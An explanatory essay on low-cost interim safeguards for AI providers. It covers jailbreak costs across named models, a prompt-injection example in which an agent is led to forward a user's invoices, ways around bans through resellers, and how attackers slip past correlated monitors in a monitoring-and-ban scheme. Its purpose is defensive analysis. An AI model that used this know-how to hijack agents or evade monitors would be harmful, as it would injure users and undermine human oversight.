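# Interim low-cost safeguards for AI misuse and security

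## What interim safeguards are and why better ones may be missing

A safeguard for an AI system is any measure that makes the system harder to misuse, hijack or steal, or that limits the harm when someone does. An interim safeguard is a low-cost or incomplete one that a provider uses until a stronger one is ready or it withdraws the system. It might be a keyword filter, a limit on new accounts, a rule that the model may not send email, or a cap on how much data leaves a server in a day. A similar idea in computer security is the compensating control, a substitute for a required control that an organisation cannot install.

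Suppose a company hosts a capable language model and sells access to it in three ways. The public uses a chat app. Developers use a programming interface (API) to send prompts to the model from their own software. Businesses use an agent product, in which the model reads mail and web pages, runs code and acts on what it finds. Together, these products handle 10 million queries a day. The company has a small safety staff and lacks the protection it would like.

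### Misuse, hijacking and theft

Misuse means that a user tries to cause harm with an AI system, such as when a customer of the chat app asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. In a real case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*.

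Hijacking means that an outsider steers the system. For example, an accountant might ask an AI agent to summarise her inbox, where one email contains hidden instructions to forward her invoices to a stranger. If the agent follows them, the accountant is the victim, so checking her identity or intentions would not have helped.

Theft means copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it generates its output. An engineer with the right permissions could copy them to a private disk, and whoever holds the copy can run the model without the provider's filters, accounts or logs. Distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers, is slower but needs no break-in. The classifiers on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, check for distillation as well as for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s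 Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

The attack surface is every route someone could use to do any of this. For the example provider, it includes the sign-up page, every API key a customer has carelessly published, every web page the agent may read, and the laptop of each employee who can access the weights.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of requests. Prompt injection, a common means of hijacking, is the use of instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads to make it act against its user or operator, like the line in the accountant's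 mail.

Many providers run a guard classifier alongside the main model. This is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or answer breaks a policy. Its detection rate is the share of harmful queries that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it blocks or flags. The example provider receives 10 million queries a day, nearly all of them harmless, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent means about 100,000 wrongly flagged queries a day. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days to read them.

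The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. Published figures often measure instead how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of tries, which can be much higher. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found from developers' own reports that prompt injection (used loosely for any input crafted to get round safeguards) succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, and p is about 7 per cent. A provider could truthfully report either 7 or 50 per cent. The independence assumption also favours the defender, because an adaptive attacker (one who studies the safeguard and changes method to defeat it) learns from each failure.

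AI models differ widely in how easily they can be compromised. The startup Gray Swan compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and an open Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Why strong protection may be missing

Nobody has a method that stops every jailbreak. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably not possible at present for any provider, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Anthropic had a motive to argue this because it was contesting the directive, but outside testers have come to much the same view. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which attacks models in partnership with their developers,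 reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The effort needed to break safeguards varies widely between systems. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same to another system, released six months later, took over seven hours and a new attack. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These results are more consistent with AISI's success in breaking every system it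 tested than they may seem. AISI's tests are older and used human specialists, while FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI thinks that an attacker with real expertise would find far more ways in.

A provider can therefore pay for safeguards that are hard, though not impossible, to break. The example provider's problem is the cost. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources put into them. Model capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across the models AISI compared, so the provider can't rely on a more capable model to solve the problem.

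Part of the cost of a safeguard is computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a general language model prompted to check traffic is easy to set up but adds compute and delay with every input. A purpose-trained classifier costs less to run but takes longer to build. Staff may be harder to find than compute, and a small company has few people to reassign. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

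Safeguards also inconvenience users. After Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

Some safeguards take a long time to build even when a provider has the money. FAR.AI attributes the most robust safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. Protection against theft usually takes longer because it covers everything around the model, including which staff can access which servers, what software those servers run, where the hardware came from, and how soon someone would notice a very large file being transferred out. Even if a provider starts this work as soon as it decides to, it may still be years from finishing when the model goes on sale.

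A provider that publishes a model's weights permanently loses some protection, because it cannot recall the weights or patch a weakness in copies it does not host. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals a developer has trained into such a model, and that whoever runs a copy can disable any monitor attached to it. As early as the GPT-4 period, Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* cited a study that undid the safety training of various Llama models for under $200. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training data looks more durable, but a provider cannot do this for a model it has already trained.

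The London group Tech against Terrorism tested 13 models whose safeguards had been removed, and all 13 failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). But failure was common, since only two of the 134 leading models in the group's survey passed, both provisionally.

### Four choices and one baseline

A provider without strong protection can withhold the system, narrow it, deploy it with interim safeguards, or deploy it without any.

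Withholding means not releasing a model, or withdrawing it after release. Clifford raised the possibility that unreliable safeguards would mean withholding future models powerful enough that a single case of misuse could be catastrophic. Honest users would then lose whatever they could have done with the model.

Narrowing means offering less of the system, or offering it to fewer people. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The example provider could narrow by selling the chat app and holding back the agent product, so that outsiders couldn't steer the agent through mail and web pages.

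Fable 5 also has a good example of an interim safeguard. Its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit development and similar tasks, which security professionals do every day, and Anthropic expects to go on blocking them "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The block is indiscriminate and hinders legitimate users, and Anthropic has given a condition for removing it but no date. The case for deploying a model with such a safeguard is partly that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can provide this time by delaying the point at which attackers get a capability cheaply. A weak defence presumably provides less time, and the provider has to estimate how much less.

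Deploying a model without safeguards can be reasonable if the model adds little to what anyone can already do. Clifford thought some safeguards on the models of his day might not be worth the inconvenience to users, because they sometimes filtered out harmless content.

The other three should be judged against withholding, though it is easy to compare them with unprotected deployment instead. Suppose that over a year the unprotected system would bring benefits of 50, in some common unit, and cause expected harm of 100. A filter that costs 5 to run removes 40 per cent of the harm. Compared with unprotected deployment, the filter produces a net gain of 35, since it avoids 40 of harm and costs 5. Compared with withholding, the filtered system produces a net loss of 15, since it brings benefits of 50 but costs 5 and leaves 60 of harm.

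Let H be the harm, B the benefit, C the cost of the filter and r the share of the harm that the filter removes. Deploying with the filter is better than deploying without it whenever rH > C. It is better than not deploying at all only when B − C > (1 − r)H. The term (1 − r)H is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has counted all its safeguards.

H should include only harm that attackers could not have done with other tools. Anthropic applies the same test when it grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. Nobody knows these quantities well, and a rough estimate may not settle a close case. But a team that has just built a filter will ask whether it helps, which is the first inequality, and the decision to deploy depends on the second.

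### Layers with holes

No single safeguard is reliable, so providers practise defence in depth, using several so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. Because perfect jailbreak resistance is lacking, Anthropic proposes using this approach to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and monitoring closely enough to shut down the ones that succeed. Bengio and colleagues arrange the layers chronologically, from training that limits undesired behaviour, through classifiers at deployment, to monitoring afterwards. Their last layer, which no provider controls, is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it.

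Layered safeguards are usually described with a model from the psychologist James Reason, who studied human error and accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it, so an accident happens only where holes line up through the whole stack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this model to AI safety and examines the case in which different techniques share failures, which should worry anyone who relies on layering.

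Layering safeguards helps only if they don't all miss the same attacks. Suppose the example provider has a filter on prompts, a filter on answers and a monitor that can cut off a session, and each misses 30 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of attacks get past all three. If the same attacks defeat all three, 30 per cent get past, and the second and third layers add cost without stopping any more attacks. Correlated failure is the tendency of safeguards to fail on the same attacks. Cheap safeguards seem especially prone to it, because a small team is likely to build them all from one set of examples, one off-the-shelf model and one idea of what an attack looks like.

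The Spokesman-Review quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying of Claude's layers that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That may well be true of Claude, but a provider has to measure whether it is true of its own layers, because having several layers does not establish it.

Moreover, in the accidents Reason describes, the holes align partly by luck, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for them. Such an attacker keeps whatever got through the first layer and works on the second. The example provider should treat 2.7 per cent as the optimistic end of the range until it has tested its three layers together against people who are trying to beat them.

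## Listing the ways in and judging which are worth closing

Three good layers of safeguards on the chat app do not stop someone who reaches the same model through the API. Before the example provider decides where to put a low-cost safeguard, it needs to know how many ways an attacker can get the same harmful result, and roughly how much effort and money each one takes.

### Writing the list

An attacker may want a harmful answer, an action by somebody else's agent, or the model's weights. For each of these, the provider lists every interface through which an attacker could get it. Billing records, live endpoints and permission tables are better sources for the list than memory, because people tend to forget things like an old model version that one large customer still uses.

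Two entries need separate rows whenever a safeguard could cover one and miss the other. A filter built on typed English may do little with Swahili or a photographed page, so languages and file types belong on the list along with products. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full technical report on its tests, recommend that developers test several languages, encoded text, images and tool use. The example provider's list might begin like this:

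| Route | Who would use it | Why it needs its own row |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat account | Curious users, petty criminals | A new account costs almost nothing |
| Paid API account | People who automate attacks | The customer writes the model's standing instructions and can send thousands of prompts |
| Cloud reseller | People the provider has banned or doesn't serve | The provider may see only the reseller's account |
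| A customer's leaked API key | Thieves | The traffic looks like a trusted customer's |
| Less common languages | Anyone whom the English filter has stopped | The filter's training data may hold few examples |
| Images, PDFs, encoded text | Anyone whom the text filter has stopped | A text filter may not read them |
| Mail and web pages that the agent reads | Outsiders who want to hijack it | The attacker needs no account |
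| The agent's tools, such as code execution | Intruders, fraudsters | The harm is an action, which a filter on answers may miss |
| Staff account | Insiders, or spies who have deceived one | It may reach the weights |

Three products, three access tiers, twenty languages and five file types make 900 combinations, which is too many for a small staff to assess. The provider can group the combinations that have the same safeguards and settings, then test a few from each group to check that the safeguards and settings do match.

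Resellers are easy to forget because they look like ordinary large customers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says he thinks account bans are currently weak because reseller marketplaces make them cheap to get around. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one.

The staff row matters more as models improve. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI isolated its internal development more strictly, encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and monitored the model's full activity, including its reasoning. The example provider can't match these measures soon, but it can count the accounts that can read the weights, which takes an afternoon.

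### Places to intervene outside the model

Some of the best places to prevent harm are outside the model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a "Misuse Chain" with three stages. First, someone gains the capabilities that the misuse requires, some from AI and some from elsewhere. The misuse then causes harm by some path, such as a fake image spreading on social media. Finally, there are consequences, which may include punishment for the perpetrator and compensation for the victim.

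One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases shows why the non-AI capabilities matter. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for toxins instead of medicines. In a few hours on a 2015 laptop, they generated a list of more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. But someone would still have to make the molecules to harm anyone with them. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on this step probably matter more than controls on the model, and suggest that companies that synthesise chemicals to order could screen their customers' orders.

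For the example provider, a more ordinary case is a fraudster who uses the chat app to write phishing mail. The fraudster also needs addresses to send from, a mail service that delivers the messages, a victim who believes them and a bank that moves the money. A filter in the chat app is poorly placed to help, because a phishing message can look just like marketing. The mail service sees who sent the message and to how many people, and the bank sees an unusual payment. The provider can still help them by logging suspicious requests, investigating accounts that keep making them, and handing over records when the police bring a warrant. These measures hardly affect honest users, although logging prompts reduces privacy.

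With small changes, the chain also fits hijacking. The attacker has to put text where the agent will read it, the agent has to have permission to do something harmful, and the victim has to fail to notice in time to undo it. In the accountant's case, the provider could intervene at any of these points without making the model better at resisting hidden instructions.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account by Anderljung and Hazell, advises developers and policymakers to prefer the later stages where they can, because more facts are available by then and a measure can single out misuse more accurately. It recommends restricting capabilities when the possible harm is severe, when later measures work badly alone, or when a restriction can avoid hindering honest use. But other people control most of the later stages, so a provider can't assume that a bank will catch the payment.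 And for an attack that could kill thousands, a remedy after the fact would do little good.

Anderljung and Hazell compare measures by how much harm each prevents per unit of benefit lost, which they calculate by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. To get the targetedness ratio, they divide the measure's detection rate by its false positive rate, then multiply by the ratio of its average effect on the misuses it catches to its average effect on the harmless uses it catches.

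Suppose that 1,000 of the example provider's 10 million daily queries are harmful, and that each does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary query does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. A filter that catches 60 per cent of harmful queries and 1 per cent of harmless ones has a ratio of 60, if blocking a query removes all of its harm or benefit. The product is 30, which makes the filter look clearly worthwhile, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that a blocked attacker gives up.

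### The cheapest route and the sum of all routes

Displacement happens when an attacker moves from a protected route to a less protected one. It matters more when the attacker is a ransomware crew, which will try every product, reseller and language until something works, than when it is a bored teenager, who will mostly stick to a free chat account.

An attacker who can switch routes needs only the effort that the easiest one takes. If the routes take effort c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the attacker needs min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), however hard the other routes are. Opportunists use whichever routes they happen to know, so the total harm they do is the sum of the harm through each route, h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, and making any route harder reduces that total.

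Suppose an attacker can use the provider's system to reach the same harmful result by five routes, which cost $50, $200, $200, $1,000 and $10,000. Assume also that the harm opportunists do through each route, in arbitrary units, is 10,000 divided by the route's cost in dollars. The harm is then 200, 50, 50, 10 and 1, or 311 in total.

| Change | Price for an attacker who switches | Harm from opportunists |
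|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 311 |
| Raise the $10,000 route to $100,000 | $50 | 310 |
| Raise one $200 route to $500 | $50 | 281 |
| Raise the $50 route to $500 | $200 | 131 |
| Raise the three cheapest routes to $500 | $500 | 71 |

Raising the price of the most expensive route tenfold has no effect on the attacker who switches routes and almost none on the opportunists. Raising the three cheapest routes to $500 multiplies the switching attacker's price by ten and removes over three quarters of the opportunists' harm. The fix in the middle of the table, improving one $200 route, cuts the opportunists' harm by about a tenth but doesn't raise the switching attacker's price. So a provider that can afford to fix only one of several equally cheap routes should expect to inconvenience only the opportunists.

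Because attackers can switch routes, protecting many routes usually helps more than perfecting the safeguard on one, and low-cost safeguards suit this approach. A team that likes hard problems may prefer to spend a year perfecting the filter on its main product while an old API version runs without one. Once the easiest routes have been made as difficult as the others, strengthening only one does not hinder an attacker who switches, so the provider has to strengthen them all together.

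The minimum applies only to routes that lead to the same harm. If the $10,000 route is a bribe to an engineer who can copy the weights, the $50 route through the chat app is no substitute for it. Theft needs its own list, and the bribe may be the cheapest entry on it. A provider that ranks all its routes by price in one table could easily neglect the one with the worst outcome.

Attackers don't know which way in is easiest either. They have to search, and may give up or be caught before they find it. But the first person to find it can publish it, and then everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

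Economists had both models before anyone applied them to language models. Jack Hirshleifer compared them in a 1983 paper on public goods, such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they helped to pay. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied them to computer security, using the example of a city wall. In the total effort case, the strength of the defence depends on all the builders' work added together. In the weakest link case, the wall has an uneven height and the enemy attacks at the lowest point. In a third case, best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

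If two defenders make efforts x₁ and x₂, the chance that the system holds is P(x₁ + x₂) for total effort and P(min(x₁, x₂)) for weakest link. When everyone chooses their own effort, the defender who gains most from security relative to its cost determines how reliable a total-effort system is, and the rest do nothing. In a weakest-link system, the defender who gains least relative to cost determines reliability. Varian's models concern defenders' choices, whereas the provider's table concerns attackers' choices. The weakest-link model carries over directly to an attacker who switches. Total effort is a looser match for opportunists, because it adds up work on a single defence, while the provider is adding up harm over many.

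Varian showed that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the number of defenders grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort difficult. This result is useful when planning a product launch, because each reseller, language and product that the example provider adds could similarly create a new easiest way in.

Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker deterred. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A small safety staff reaches that maximum early. Raising the price of an attack from $50 to $500 will deter people who would gain less than $500 from it, and there may be many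 of them, but not an intelligence service.

### Displacement across the market

An attacker who can switch between one company's products can also switch companies. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives the clearest evidence of how much the price of an attack varies from one company to another.

Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. They collected 67 attack components, mostly adapted from publications, code repositories and forums, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more, and ran the attacks that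 passed this second round on all 72.

An answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed relevant to the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to each model and domain separately.

The random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The tester's attacks found 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set of attacks found one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 price for those two models is only a lower bound, with 95 per cent confidence, on what this method would cost if a universal jailbreak exists.

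An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an average over 63 is not quite the right price. A second calculation in the same work models an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, stops at the first confirmed success and gets little credit for near-duplicates. That attacker would pay $102 to $206 to jailbreak Grok and $307 to $581 to jailbreak Gemini, depending on the domain. The models rank in the same order as before, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, at $24, but in the second calculation it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. The comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than any single dollar figure.

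Biology was the one domain where Grok didn't break, and the other three models didn't break there either. Someone could easily get help with a chemical weapon from two of these four models, but couldn't easily get help with a pathogen from any of them. Gleave attributes this partly to every company having started with biology, which gave those safeguards more time to mature. The line between harmful and harmless questions is also clearer in biology than in chemistry. A provider should therefore compare itself with the market one domain at a time.

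Outside biology, an attacker can choose whichever of the four companies' models is cheapest to break. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, an attacker could still switch to Grok and pay $58. If xAI made Grok as hard to break as Fable 5, the lowest price would rise to Gemini's $278, nearly five times as much. The attacker would also lose little capability by switching. On benchmarks from F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, the latest flagship models' average performance ranged from roughly 38 to 53 per cent, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93.

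The leaderboard has limits that affect how a provider should use it:

- **Attacks.** Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which work better against the strongest models. A determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks, according to The Cognitive Revolution.
- **Price.** For an attacker without FAR.AI's tools, the dollar figures indicate only relative difficulty.
- **Usefulness.** Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct or would have helped. Older research found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, but the loss nearly vanishes in newer models, so it offers little comfort.
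- **Missed successes.** The automated judges missed about 24 per cent of the jailbroken answers that human reviewers confirmed, and wrongly counted only about 2 per cent of the failures. The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.
- **Products.** All the tests used text chat through an API, so they give no price for hijacking an agent. The prompt-injection results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker of Gray Swan (2026) fill part of that gap. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as iAfrica reported.

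FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of its listed techniques can reliably get usable help in the five domains. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but if it fails, people can break it with techniques that competitors already block with publicly described defences. A small provider may not be able to afford those defences yet, but the test is a fairly cheap way to find out whether its safeguards are the weakest on the market.

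There is an economic argument for a standard of this kind. Varian found that in a weakest-link system, a rule that sets a level of due care and makes only those who fall below it pay for a failure can produce the right amount of effort, while making each party pay for any failure generally does not. The Minimal Standard similarly sets a level, but FAR.AI can't make anyone pay for missing it. There is also no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models and deployments, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out for biology.

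The July prices will soon be out of date. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, and xAI has already replaced the version of Grok that did badly. Grok 4.7 ranks third for security in an undated edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93, while Grok 4.3 scored 16 in July. F5 Labs runs a different test, so its result doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would meet the Minimal Standard, but providers may be wrong to keep treating Grok as the easy alternative.

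### When one provider's safeguard still helps

A filter can be worth using even if a weaker model is always available. The filter from earlier prevented 30 units of harm for each unit of benefit lost. If a share d of the attackers it blocks get equally good help elsewhere, a rough estimate of the new ratio is 30 × (1 − d), which drops below 1 only when d is more than about 97 per cent. Honest users can switch too, which reduces the benefit lost and slightly improves the ratio. A filter with a worse false positive rate would start from a much lower ratio, so less switching by attackers would bring it below 1.

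How close d comes to 97 per cent depends on the attacker and the harm. Opportunists often don't switch. Those who do have to keep asking, and according to FAR.AI they may give up or attract enough attention to get caught before they find a vulnerable model. Anderljung and Hazell argue, using the example of toxins, that a restriction is still worthwhile even if some people can get round it by training their own model, because it reduces the number of people who can cause the harm.

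The alternative also has to be as capable as the example provider's model. If that model can do something dangerous that weaker-guarded models can't, attackers whom its safeguards drive elsewhere lose that capability. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, like Anthropic's, doesn't count what existing tools can already do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The advantage lasts until an open-weight model can do the same thing. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, so from then on no hosted provider's filter makes the capability hard to get.

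Hijacking and theft are different because the attacker may want something only one target has. A spy who wants this accountant's invoices, or a thief who wants this provider's weights, gains nothing from a weaker target elsewhere. But a fraudster who would take anyone's invoices will move on. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a game to the older models called "weakest target", and the name fits this case. The move makes the provider's customers safer and somebody else's less safe. That may be reason enough for the provider to install the safeguard, but the provider should not count all of the avoided harm as a gain to the public.

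The case for acting is strongest when the provider is the cheapest option for attackers. If breaking its safeguards cost $20 and the next cheapest option cost $58, every attacker who compares prices would choose it, and a few cheap fixes would raise the price for all of them.

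## Estimating how much a weak safeguard reduces risk

The filter in the earlier example caught 60 per cent of harmful queries. A small company's first monitor might catch only 5 per cent of the queries from someone trying to hide. Such a monitor is almost worthless if the attacker needs only one answer to cause harm. But some of the worst harms take a long series of answers, and the attacker has to get every query past the monitor.

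Let d be the monitor's detection rate per query and n the number of queries the attacker needs. If every query has the same independent chance of detection, the attacker gets all of them through with probability (1 − d)^n, so the provider catches the attacker at least once with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. For d = 0.05 and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. The monitor would catch half of such attackers by their 14th query. Repeated tries help the defender here, as long as one detection ends the attempt, whereas they helped the attacker in the case of prompt injection.

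### Greenblatt and Shlegeris's proposal

The example comes from Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. They ask how a company could sell access to a dangerous model that people can jailbreak, assuming defences no stronger than those of the then-current Claude 2 and GPT-4. Their main case is a small group who want to make a biological weapon but aren't leading experts and would get stuck without AI. The model gives them the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that this would take at least hundreds of queries, so 100 is a cautious figure.

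Their plan goes roughly like this:

1. The provider removes biology data, particularly on virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training and checks that the model is weak at biology.
2. It trains a second model on the removed data and sells it through a separate endpoint, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who have proved their identity, for example with a passport.
3. It trains this second model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, though the plan doesn't rely much on the refusals.
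4. Several imperfect monitors check the queries and answers. They might use different base models and training data, and some might see only the question, only the answer or a paraphrase.
5. Experts read the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1 per cent of the total, and may read a random sample as well.
6. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer permanently and refers the case to the FBI. Attempting a jailbreak also leads to a ban.

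To beat this, an attacker would have to get past the model and all the monitors repeatedly, with little chance to practise, since every failure risks a ban. The example provider can't carry out the first step on a model it has already trained, but it could still set up the monitors, audits and bans.

The 5 per cent is an illustration, and a provider can't look up the true figure for its own monitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which combination of safeguards works best, because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still a research problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red teams, the testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf, can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more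 research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would accept their own plan only if red teams of biology and AI experts faced a very high chance of detection when sending a moderate number of varied queries, say 50. If each query had a 5 per cent chance of detection, the monitors would catch a team sending 50 queries 92 per cent of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. This table gives the chance of catching an attacker before the last query, for three detection rates:

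| Queries needed | 1% detection | 5% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

In a footnote, Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider a model that occasionally gives really good answers, so that one to 30 queries would be dangerous. They doubt that this would help much with bioterrorism, but say that the disagreement might depend on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse risk low, and finds this difficult to argue when a small number of requests can do significant harm. The number of requests needed to do harm will probably fall as models improve, because a better model does more with each one. An agent can work for hours on one prompt, so the developer in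 the example should have its monitor score each action the agent takes as well as each prompt.

The assumption that queries are independent is more doubtful. An attacker who finds wording that the monitor doesn't recognise will keep using it. If 30 per cent of attackers have a method that the monitor never detects, the chance of catching a given attacker is 0.7 × 99.4 per cent, or about 70 per cent, and sending more queries can't raise it above 70 per cent.

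A test that measured only the average detection rate across all attackers' queries would miss this. That rate would be 3.5 per cent, and the formula would then give a 97 per cent chance of catching an attacker. Whenever some attackers are easier to detect than others, using the average rate in the formula overstates the share of attackers that the provider will catch. The provider should therefore record how many attackers it catches in a test, as well as how many queries. Adding monitors would help only to the extent that their failures aren't correlated.

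Bans matter as much as detection. If a banned attacker can open another account, 100 queries lead to about five bans, so the attacker needs six accounts. Six chat accounts cost almost nothing, but they are much harder to get if each requires a false passport. Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a delay. In their main test, the developer doesn't ban red team members but tells them when a ban would have happened and adds the time needed to get a replacement account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. If a new account takes two days to get, five bans add ten days. In *safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, OpenAI warns that blocking an end user works only if the developer stops that person from opening a new account.

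The provider also has to act on a flag before the attacker finishes. If the attacker can send 50 more queries while a flag waits for a reviewer, only flags on the first 50 of the 100 queries can help, and the chance of stopping the attempt drops to 92 per cent. If the attacker can send 80 more, it drops to 64 per cent. A script can send 100 queries in minutes, so the provider needs to slow or pause an account that draws many flags, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest.

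### Many attackers

Even if all these assumptions hold, there may be many attackers. With 200 independent attackers, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of evading the monitor, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70 per cent. The expected number who get through is 1.2, compared with 200 if there were no monitor. That would be an excellent result if the attackers were attempting fraud, but it might be unacceptable if they were trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands.

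Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that the provider can respond as cases accumulate. They suggest a rule that the provider must shut the endpoint or make the monitoring much more reliable, perhaps by paying for more human audits, if more than three FBI investigations are open into attempts to build bioweapons with its models. If attackers come one at a time, the chance that any of them succeeds before the fourth case is only about 2 per cent. But only attackers the monitor catches count towards the limit. If 30 per cent of attackers have a method the monitor can't detect, the chance that one succeeds before the fourth case rises to roughly three in four.

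There may be more attackers than the plan expects. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of users had asked how to make bioweapons or poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons, and asking once takes far less effort than a campaign of 100 queries. The number of serious attempts among these users is therefore probably far lower, but nobody knows how many attempts went undetected.

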